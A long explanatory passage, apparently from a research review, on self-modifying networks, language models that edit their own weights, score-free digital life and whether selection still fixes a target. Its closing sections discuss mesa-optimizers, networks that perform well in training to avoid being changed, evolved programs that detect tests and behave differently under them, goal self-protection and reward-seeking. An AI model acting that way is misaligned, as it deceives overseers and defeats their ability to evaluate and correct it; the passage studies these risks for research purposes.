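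No theorem covers this case, because the proofs concern separate parameters with random mutations, whereas in FME the same weights choose the actions and generate the changes. The score and the ability to self-modify could therefore improve together. Luck also affects scores in FME, so it could shift running time from one lineage to another even under the greedy rule.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber's experiments used the buffer of 100 buckets instead of the greedy rule, so several lineages could survive, as population selection requires. Even if nearly all the running time went to the top bucket, that bucket could hold 100 versions. This makes it more plausible that FME selected for better self-modification on the pole-balancing task, but the results of Clune and colleagues suggest that the opposite could also happen. If most self-made changes lower the reward, a version that hardly changes itself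 will produce successors with nearly the same score. These would land in the same bucket, which keeps only its 100 most recent versions, and gradually displace versions that change themselves more.

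## Language models that edit their own weights

A large language model can write a program that inspects a network's weights and replaces some of them, using what it has learned about how such networks work. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, a Python session with the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B. This small open model often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights without any training, and the small model's accuracy on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Keel* (2026) extends the approach to a model that answers questions about images, again with a stronger model as the editor.

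In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own weights. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 its weights and its graded answers to practice problems, let it run itself up to 20 times, and asked it to get better at competition mathematics. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

### A session, step by step

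In each turn of a session, the model writes code or requests a run of itself on problems or texts. The system rejects code that computes gradients or runs an optimizer, so every new weight value has to come from a program the model writes. The edits apply to a copy, and the model doing the editing keeps its original weights throughout.

One early session went as follows:

1. The model received its graded answers to 256 practice problems. At a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, 80.5% ran out of tokens, but 96% of those that finished were right. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long.
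2. It requested its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, for answers that finished and answers that did not. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction, u.
3. It wrote code to change how strongly one layer's output points along that direction.
4. It requested a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds.
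5. Its first edits, to layers 56 and 48 of 64, mostly made the answers worse, so it dropped them and looked at earlier layers. An edit to layer 8 came out ahead in three tests in a row, and the model submitted it.

The edit to layer 8 has the form

new W = W − α u uᵀW

where W is a matrix through which the layer writes its output, u has length one, and α is the share of the direction to remove. If W returns (3, 4) for some input and u is (0, 1), then α = 0.05 changes the output to (3, 3.8). The model used this value of α and calculated u from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers.

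For each problem, a paired test subtracts the fraction of correct answers without the edit from the fraction with it. A problem that goes from one correct answer in three to two in three counts as +0.33. The estimated gain is the average of these differences over all problems. Using the same random seeds with and without the edit removes some of the random variation but not all of it, because the same seed does not always reproduce the same answer.

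The three tests of the layer-8 edit, on 20, 30 and 39 problems, showed gains of 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points. The final evaluation used 490 problems that had not appeared in any session, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The gain was 1.1 points, from 57.2% to 58.3%, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.038).

### Eight attempts with a final check

In later sessions, Fan and colleagues set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not read. After the model chose an edit, the system tested it once on 256 of these problems and reported the result. The model then submitted or withdrew the edit. The model could also compare up to four edits in a single run. The table shows the first eight of these sessions, with gains in percentage points over the unedited model and standard errors in brackets.

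| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in seven layers | 2.5 (1.2) | 0.5, not significant |
| 2 | One direction subtracted five times over in layer 63 | 6.6 (1.5) | 4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |
| 5 | Log decay rate raised by 0.5 in layer 62 | 0.2 (1.2) | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Log decay rate lowered by 0.5 in nine layers | 0.2 (1.2) | Withdrawn |
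| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 (1.2) | 6.6 |

The best edit, from session 8, changed how fast the model forgets. Three quarters of its layers are gated DeltaNets, which store what they read in fast weights, as a DeltaNet does, but also shrink those weights at every step so that old content fades. The share they keep per step is

exp(−a · ln(1 + e^(z + b)))

where z depends on the input, a is the decay rate and b is the time-step bias. If a is 1 and z + b is −3, for example, a layer keeps 95.3% per step, and 9% of the old content is left after 50 steps. Adding 0.5 to b lowers these figures to 92.4% and 2%. According to the model's own explanation, faster decay would make its long reasoning less likely to get stuck. The edit therefore altered a learning rule inside the network, but it was the rule for storing context, not the procedure by which the model edits its weights.

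Both successful edits seem to work by helping the model finish its answers before it runs out of tokens. Without an edit, 33.6% of answers ran out, compared with 28.8% after the edit from session 2 and 26.1% after the one from session 8. Dividing accuracy by the share of answers that finished gives about 86% in all three cases, so the increase in finished answers can explain the whole gain without any improvement in mathematical skill.

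The gains from sessions 2 and 8 are too large to result from picking the best of eight attempts (p < 0.00001 for each). However, the check did not reliably predict how large a gain would be. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result in the check, but session 1's edit went on to gain 0.5 points and session 8's gained 6.6, possibly in part because the check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer.

Fan and colleagues also say that the model "keeps getting better", because accuracy rose with each submitted edit, from 57.8% to 61.3% to 63.8%. But every session started from the base weights, and the check compared each edit only with the base model, so a new submission replaced the previous one even if it was worse. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, which made them eight separate attempts at the same task. Three different results in random order would rise steadily one time in six.

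Results also vary widely between attempts when a stronger model does the editing. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra edit two smaller Qwen models in 16 separate runs. Three runs on the same small model and mathematics task gained 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. In a run on the 9-billion-parameter model, one candidate gained 29.69 points on practice problems but lost 0.35 on new ones. Astra kept the original weights in this run and five others.

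### Simpler ways to find an edit

Fan and colleagues do not compare the self-edits with gradient training or with random edits, so it is unclear how much the model's reasoning contributed. Other researchers have made such comparisons for Astra's edit of the 0.8-billion-parameter model.

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradient descent to train a few of the small model's weights on its own correct answers. Training 140 weights raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4% to 39.0%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Training 1,398 weights on 50 examples for two minutes gave about 40%. Choosing the 1,398 weights at random instead of by gradient gave only 16.3%, but with 139,750 weights, random choice worked equally well. Astra had changed about that many weights, so the small size of its edit is not impressive in itself.

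Astra's edit still had an advantage at a higher reasoning limit of 32,768 tokens. It reached 52.1%, while the best edit found by gradient descent, applied at half strength, reached 46.7%. Combining the two edits gave 62.2%, so the two methods had found partly different improvements.

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) replaced most of Astra's search with linear programming, a standard way to find the best values under linear constraints. Astra had taken 15 minutes to find a direction associated with looping, then about eight hours to decide which weights to change along it and by how much. The linear program made those decisions in a few minutes. Its edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's, and the edited model scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% with Astra's edit. When the direction came from a simple repetition detector, so that no language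 model was used to design the edit, the score was 47.8%.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra's edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's hidden states along a chosen direction. They compare Astra to a clever researcher who applies known methods. Honnibal (2026) adds in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra improved the small model by writing Python programs and running the model, not just by looking at its raw weights.

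The same points apply to the 27-billion-parameter model's edit of layer 8, which also weakens a direction. They apply less well to its best edit, which changed a different kind of parameter. But that edit adds one number to the same setting in 48 layers. The model's main contribution was choosing which setting to change, since a person who had thought of it could have tested a handful of values in an afternoon.

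### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family, in one full session each:

- The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. Nine in ten of its pieces of code failed, it never ran itself, and at one point it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights".
- The 4-billion-parameter model ran 17 paired tests. The unedited version solved 40–50% of the problems in each, and the edited version solved none. It kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end.
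- The 9-billion-parameter model mostly added random noise. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any harm. The edit it submitted lowered its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

They conclude from these sessions that a model's ability to improve itself emerges with scale, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because no model improved itself under equal conditions. The 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edit in its only full session with the same token limit as the smaller models. It succeeded in later sessions with a lower limit, which made tests faster, but the smaller models had no such sessions. The comparison does show a difference in judgement, since only the largest model consistently acted on its test results. *IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark of weight editing without gradients, likewise found that the best editors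 differed from the others by repeatedly revising their edits to account for side effects.

A second task offers a fairer comparison. Fan and colleagues copied each model and replaced eight rows of one matrix in the copy with random numbers, spread 200 times as widely as the matrix's normal values. None of the damaged copies solved any test problems. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, with no information except that some values were corrupt.

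The largest model first tried editing the earliest layers, but those edits failed. It then calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in each output matrix it examined. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others. The model wrote a rule that capped weights at 15 times the median, which reduced the largest weight in the damaged rows from 10.1 to 0.108, compared with 0.071 in the original model.

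The repair raised accuracy on 200 new text problems from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On six sets of image problems not used in the session, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. The model had capped weights in 19 healthy matrices as well as the damaged one. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0% on the text problems, so the unnecessary changes prevented more than a third of the possible recovery.

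None of the smaller models repaired its copy. The 9-billion-parameter model printed a statistic in which the damaged matrix differed from the others by a factor of eight, but did not comment on the difference.

The repair is good evidence that the largest model can find a fault by testing its guesses, though each model had only one try. It is weaker evidence of self-repair, because a healthy model made the repair. The fault was also easy to spot with the right statistic. In a trial, noise only 60 times as wide as normal had hardly affected accuracy, so the experiment does not cover damage that is both harmful and hard to see.

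### Is the model its own optimizer?

Fan and colleagues write that "the model is its own optimizer", which is a fair description of the update rule. Gradient descent uses a formula that people chose to turn errors into weight changes, while here the model chooses what to measure, which weights to change and by how much. It also influences whether an edit is accepted, because it can withdraw the edit after receiving the result of the check.

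People contributed more than the phrase "edit their own weights" suggests. They supplied the practice problems, the grading and the reserved check. They instructed the model to begin with its wrong and unfinished answers, look for the components responsible and compare versions on the same problems. They also gave it ready-made functions for finding the direction between two groups of hidden states and for removing a direction from a matrix. The edit to layer 8 consists of just those two operations, although the best edit used neither.

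Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, divide the work differently. Their system, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a new text or a few examples of a task and writes a "self-edit", which contains training material and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary gradient descent then trains the model on that material. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning improves the model's self-edits:

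1. The model writes several self-edits for the same text or task.
2. The system trains a separate copy of the model with each one and tests the copies.
3. It discards the copies, and trains the model to write more self-edits like those that helped.

In one experiment, the model had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. Its accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage itself, and 47.0% after training on its own notes once the outer loop had improved its note-writing. In another, a small model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. The share of these self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after it. The test used only eight puzzles, selected because the model could solve them with suitable training. With five self-edits per puzzle, the scores correspond to 8 and 29 successes out of 40.

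SEAL is therefore meta-learning with a conventional outer optimizer. The model controls what it learns from, but gradient descent makes every change to its weights in both the inner and outer loops. The 27-billion-parameter model has more control over its weights, but nothing trains it to edit them better, so any skill it has at editing comes from its original training.

### One edit or repeated improvement

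For self-improvement to repeat, an edit must raise accuracy and leave the model able to make another useful edit. For progress to speed up, the edited model must also be better at editing than its predecessor. A self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) at least has the right structure for this, because each change it makes to itself can affect how it makes the next one. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, no edited model did any editing. They list having an edited model run the next session on itself as future work.

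SEAL partly demonstrates self-referential meta-learning. After each round of the outer loop, the changed model writes better self-edits, but an outer optimizer produces the improvement.

The best self-edit might help with a second round, because a model that gets stuck less often could waste fewer turns. There is also still room to improve, since about a quarter of the model's answers run out of tokens. But its edits were tuned for mathematics, and editing weights consists largely of writing code. When Syed stopped the small model from looping on mathematics problems, its coding did not improve and may have become slightly worse.

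The gains may also run out quickly. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) stresses that Astra's edit removed an obstacle but added no mathematical ability. Astra raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, another small model but one that rarely loops, only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Hu and colleagues similarly found much smaller gains in the 9-billion-parameter model than in the weaker one. This is a problem for models that edit themselves, because those with the most obvious faults are the least able to fix them.

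Researchers could test whether editing makes a model a better editor by having the base model and an edited model each run sessions on the same starting weights, then comparing the results on new problems. They would need many sessions for each editor, because only three of the eight checked sessions produced an edit, and the gains from those edits ranged from 0.5 to 6.6 points.

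## Whether the fixed target is removed or moved into selection

In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the language model determined its own weight changes, but people chose the problems and graded the answers. Other self-changing systems divide the work similarly.

| System | What proposes changes | What accepts them | Who sets the score | What the system cannot alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's 1993 network | The network, from trained starting weights | Every change stays | People (error) | Its reading and writing equations |
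| SRWM (Irie and colleagues) | The matrix, from trained starting weights | Every change stays until a reset | People (loss or reward) | The delta rule, other layers, the resets |
| SSA learner (Schmidhuber and colleagues) | The learner's own instructions | A check on the rate of reward | People (reward) | The comparison, the clock, the reward |
| Gödel machine (Schmidhuber) | A search for provably useful rewrites | A proof | People at first (utility) | Its hardware, and any code without a proof |
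| FME (Kirsch and Schmidhuber) | The network | More running time for higher scores | People (reward) | Its architecture, the selection procedure |
| Optimizers that train one another (Metz and colleagues) | Learned optimizers, using estimated gradients | Contests between pairs | People (results on chosen tasks) | How the system estimates gradients and runs contests |
| Learned evolution strategy (Lange and colleagues) | The current strategy | A new best score | People (test functions) | Its network design, the method of sampling |
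| Hypernetworks (Pedersen and colleagues) | The parent's stochastic part | Survival of the best third | People (game score) | Its random output layer, the constant noise |
| Genomes of numbers (Lu, Towers and Foerster) | Inherited parameters plus noise | Survival of the top few | People (one number in the genome) | The mutation equations |
| Escher-Loop (Liu, Guo and colleagues) | Optimizer programs | Ratings from contests | People (a fixed evaluator) | The evaluator, the language model's weights |
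| Self-editing language model (Fan and colleagues) | The unedited model | The model, after a check | People (correct answers) | The grading, the ban on gradients |

People set the score in every row, although the Gödel machine, a theoretical design, could in principle replace its own.

### Is selection an optimizer?

Pedersen and colleagues write that their networks evolve "not through an external optimiser" but through self-reference. Kirsch and Schmidhuber raised this view but left it open. The argument for it is that an optimizer normally determines the changes, while FME only chooses among networks that have changed themselves. On this view the outer optimizer is gone, because selection sets a standard but no designed rule determines how the weights should change to meet it.

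The opposing view is that selecting by a designer's score is optimization towards that score. Hill climbing, for example, makes random changes with no preferred direction, but it counts as an optimization method because it keeps the changes that raise the score. FME replaces the random changes with changes the network makes to itself, and that difference alone seems unlikely to stop it from being an optimization method.

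Selection gives much less guidance per step than a gradient. Choosing one of eight versions conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, even if each version has a million weights, while a gradient gives a number for every weight. Selection is still an optimizer, though a weak one, and small amounts of guidance add up over many rounds.

A more modest view is that these systems take over the update rule but leave the score and the acceptance rule outside their control. This fits most of the table, though the division is a matter of degree. The SRWM cannot change the form of its update, and the SSA learner has some control over when its next check comes.

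### Reversing the score

To compare these views, we can ask what the system would become if we reversed the score, so that the worst result counted as the best, and changed nothing else.

For the genomes of numbers, the answer is exact. Each parameter changes by

new xᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ + noise

and x₀ is the score. Now define zᵢ = −xᵢ. The equation for z has the same form, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. Keeping the genomes with the lowest x₀ means keeping those with the highest z₀. If all the values start at zero, the reversed experiment is therefore a mirror image of the original, with scores falling as fast as they used to rise. The mutation equations have no direction of their own, so the score supplies all of it.

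On the task where two levers swap places, if FME's selection score changed sign but the network still received its true reward as an input, the versions that leave a rewarding lever and stay with an unrewarding one would get the most running time. Selection would then produce a learner that avoids reward, with the same equations and inputs as before. Whether the network treats a reward as a signal to stay or to leave therefore depends on the outside score.

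In the CartPole experiment, Pedersen and colleagues reversed the controls but not the score, and the hypernetworks went back to balancing the pole. If they had reversed the score instead, the population would have evolved to drop the pole as fast as possible, which is a much easier task. Reversing the score in the arithmetic experiment would also make the task easier, because almost any random program would already do well by giving wrong answers, and SSA would have little left to improve.

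Reversing an SRWM's loss during training would lead gradient descent to starting weights, W₀, that learn to give wrong labels. Reversing it after training would have no effect, because training has already built the target into W₀ and the running matrix keeps every change regardless of the loss.

It is harder to predict what the self-editing language model would do if the final check reported losses as gains. The model might keep a harmful edit, but it might also detect the error, because it had instructions to get better at mathematics and could compare answers itself. The direction of its changes comes partly from those instructions and its original training.

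If the score used in training or selection were reversed, the systems without a language model would develop in the opposite direction, provided their changes affect the score at all. Removing the outer optimizer therefore does not remove the fixed target. Whether selection counts as an "optimizer" still depends on the definition. The thought experiment best fits the view that only the update rule has moved inside the system, because the system would still change itself by the same equations but reach a different result.

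### Changing tasks and changing rivals

A target looks less fixed if the environment keeps changing. In a small demonstration by Pedersen and colleagues, policies moved around a grid and scored the value of the square where they stopped. Midway through the run, the values changed and the best square moved. The best policy on the first grid left no lasting descendants, and the best policy on the second came from a different lineage that had split off before the change. Keeping several lineages alive seems to have helped, at least in this run.

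Changing the grid altered which behaviour scored well, so the system had to find a new way to meet the criterion. The criterion itself stayed the same, because a higher value still counted as better, and people chose both sets of values.

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that meta-learning still takes place in a closed world, except that the researcher specifies a range of tasks instead of one. To get a network to handle new tasks, researchers usually train it on some tasks from this range and test it on others. The best possible agent then identifies the task and applies a solution it learned in training, so it need not be able to learn anything truly unforeseen.

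This criticism applies to the SRWM experiments. The networks learned classes of images they had never seen, but always in the kind of task people had trained them on. The criticism applies less directly to the hypernetworks, because selection continued after the controls changed. They adapted to a change that was new to them, but only through the testing of many descendants on the new version of the task.

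Competition can also change what it takes to succeed. In Escher-Loop, an optimizer's rating depends on its rivals, so an optimizer that wins today may lose later without getting worse. A fixed evaluator still determines the winner of each contest, so reversing its results would reward the optimizers that write the worst programs.

However, competition can remove the end point of learning even when the rule for winning stays fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, paper has the advantage when most of the population plays rock. Once paper becomes common, scissors has the advantage, and so on. No strategy is best against all the others, so the best choice changes as the population does.

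### Programs with no score

Some artificial worlds have no score at all. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a computer's memory with random programs and let them interact. One of their systems, BFF, repeats three steps:

1. Pick two programs at random, each 64 bytes long, and join them into one string of 128 bytes.
2. Run the string as a program, up to a maximum number of steps. It can overwrite any part of itself as it runs.
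3. Cut the string in half and return both halves to the population.

Nothing in BFF evaluates the programs, and no built-in procedure reproduces them. Programs that copy themselves over their partners still tend to appear and take over. A program lasts until something overwrites it, and no other criterion determines which programs remain.

The reversed-score test cannot be applied to BFF because BFF has no score to reverse. Adding a rule that deletes programs when they make too many copies would introduce a new score rather than reverse an existing one. BFF therefore has no fixed target in the sense of a score that the system cannot change.

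Its designers still fix the instruction set, the length of the programs, the random pairing and the limit on steps. These choices can determine whether self-copying programs appear. Such programs are possible in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, but the team never saw one arise.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, measured how much the ingredients matter. They drew random programs until they found one that could copy itself:

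| How they drew the bytes | Average number of programs drawn |
|---|---|
| All byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Half of the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 as common as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because BFF programs read and write at two positions on the string. If these positions start 64 bytes apart, a program can copy itself into its partner without first lining them up. People who know this can make self-copying programs about 300 times as common without rewarding anything.

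Running BFF took about five million programs on average to produce the first self-copier, so a well-chosen random draw was much faster. But self-copiers could spread only when programs interacted. Persistence works as an acceptance rule in BFF because programs can overwrite each other.

Older artificial worlds often had more built in. Thomas Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, had no set tasks, but Ray wrote its first self-copying program by hand. Avida, the platform that Clune and colleagues used, has a built-in copy instruction and gives extra processor time to programs that solve tasks.

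Without a score, nothing makes the surviving programs useful to people, so Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues added one back in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026). They gave random 32-byte programs the task of calculating a polynomial, such as the square of a number. A program that fails has a 30% chance of interacting with another. For a program that passes, the chance is 100% minus a penalty for each step it takes. With the usual penalty, a program that passes in half of the 512 permitted steps has an 85% chance.

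However, passing the test does not copy a program, so one that solves its task but cannot copy itself eventually gets overwritten. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later copiers needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for solving tasks. The tasks sped up this transition, but it also happened without them.

Persistence and the designers' score are separate pressures in this world. If Cicala and colleagues reversed the score, self-copying programs would presumably still take over, because they do so even without tasks. But selection would no longer preserve the code that solves the tasks.

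When the team replaced the programs' self-copying with a built-in copying rule, the system solved more of the harder tasks. But populations that worked in isolation, each on the score for a single task, solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, even when partly right answers counted. Populations that occasionally exchanged programs across all 32 tasks did far better, because solutions to easy tasks became starting points for harder ones.

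Lehman and colleagues see persistence as one reason why biological evolution copes so well with events that nobody foresaw. Zebra mussels, for example, reached the Great Lakes in the late 1980s in the ballast tanks of ships, then spread rapidly in waters where they had not evolved. Lehman and colleagues explain such robustness by four conditions that work together:

- Only lineages that persist through unexpected changes remain.
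- Evolution keeps producing many different ways of living, so some may suit conditions that have not yet arisen.
- Each species changes the environment of others and so keeps creating new tests.
- Any part of an organism can change, including how it learns.

Self-referential networks mainly address the last condition. In most experiments, people supply the tests, and the populations are small or have a single member.

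The biological evidence shows that robustness can arise without a score, but it overrepresents successes. People notice the species that invade new waters and overlook those that die on arrival. Evolution has persisted even though most lineages have died out, and it had billions of years and enormous populations. Persistence alone does not guarantee adaptable designs, because selection can suppress the ability to adapt, as Clune and colleagues found with their digital organisms.

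### What a network comes to pursue

The score used to select a network is not the same as the network's own goal, if it has one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap. People have optimised the cap's shape to keep water in the bottle, but the cap does not look for ways to do so. A trained network may likewise score well without pursuing any goal.

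Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with networks that do pursue something. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training selects networks that perform well on the training tasks.
2. On complex tasks, a network may perform well by searching for actions that serve an objective of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer.
3. Training evaluates the results and not the objective. Different objectives that lead to equally good results in training get the same score.
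4. In new circumstances, these objectives can call for different actions. The network may then pursue the wrong one with great skill.

For example, people might train a robot to clean rooms, and it might instead learn the objective of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. Both objectives lead to the same behavior in training, but in a room with a potted plant, the robot might tip out the soil and vacuum it up.

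In a more worrying version of the argument, a network understands that it is in training and performs well to avoid being changed, then pursues a different objective later. But behaving differently under test does not require understanding. In a minority of Cicala and colleagues' runs, programs evolved to stop early during tests, which reduced the penalty for using many steps, but not when they interacted with other programs. They relied on a memory cell that held the input, a number from 0 to 15, during tests and was always zero otherwise, so a nonzero value meant that a test was under way. These programs are only 32 bytes long and do not plan. Selection favoured the difference because the penalty applied only in tests.

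Self-modification adds another way for the score to diverge from the goal, because even a network that starts with the intended objective could overwrite it. Irie and colleagues, citing Hubinger and colleagues, warn that there is "no guarantee" against this in an SRWM.

One argument is that a capable agent would protect its goal, because changing it would probably lead the agent to do less for the current one. The Gödel machine has this protection built in, because it evaluates any new utility function by the old one. But the argument assumes that an agent represents its goal, predicts the effects of a change and can prevent that change. Nobody has shown that an SRWM can do any of these things. An agent that could do all three would protect a mistaken goal just as well as the intended one.

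Continued selection gives a different kind of protection. SSA and FME keep evaluating changes, so they can remove or stop running versions that earn less reward. This protects the level of reward but not a particular goal. If two versions earn the same reward for different reasons, selection does not favor either, and the population can drift between them.

### Traits that the score does not target

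A trait can spread because it happens to go with a high score, even if the score does not target it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits in language models with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a version has, w is how many copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures selection and is positive if versions with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures how the trait changes between a version and its copies.

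Suppose half of a population has the trait (z = 1) and half does not (z = 0). Those with it leave three copies each and the others leave one, so the mean number of copies, w̄, is 2. The covariance between the trait and the number of copies is 0.5, and dividing it by w̄ gives a first term of 0.25. If the copies are exact, the share with the trait rises from 50% to 75%.

Now suppose the versions rewrite themselves as they run, and this removes the trait from a third of the copies that inherit it. The second term becomes −0.25, which cancels the first, so the share stays at 50% even though selection favours the trait as strongly as before.

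People design the mutations behind the second term in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, whereas the networks in a self-referential population help determine them. Reversing the score would change which versions leave more copies, but not the rule they use to rewrite themselves. In the example, versions with the trait would leave one copy each and the others three, so the share with the trait would fall to about 17%.

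The trait could be a goal, so self-modification may remove a goal even if it produces high scores and spreads under selection. A goal may also persist despite adding nothing to the score, because the networks keep recreating it.

### When varied tasks favour seeking the score

One possible goal is the score itself. A network that learns what earns reward and then does it could succeed on many tasks without a separate skill for each.

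Variety might favour this strategy because it leaves fewer updates for each task-specific skill. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. With one task, both a skill specific to that task and the general strategy of seeking reward can benefit from all 1,000. If the updates are split evenly among 100 tasks, each specific skill gets only ten, but the general strategy can still benefit from all of them.

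*Physics of RL*, a blog post, explores this idea with a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. On a log-log plot, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking becomes dominant from those where it doesn't.

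Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

This supports the idea that varied selection can favour seeking the score, but it does not make that outcome inevitable. Variety favours general strategies of every kind, and reward-seeking has to compete with the others. Arithmetic, for example, is also useful in many environments, and a network can be good at it without seeking reward.

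The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one language model, taken from different stages of reinforcement learning, that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions acted more in line with what the grader wanted. vigji tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), but did not find it. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the negative result limits how far the finding generalises but does not refute it.

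Self-referential networks have not had a comparable test. FME selected networks that followed a reward from one lever to the other, but a network can do that by reflex. To test whether a network pursues the reward signal itself, researchers could let it choose between earning a reward and making its reward input register one it had not earned. Under FME, faking the input would bring the network no extra running time if selection used a separate record of the reward. If selection also used the faked signal, the network would control its own score.
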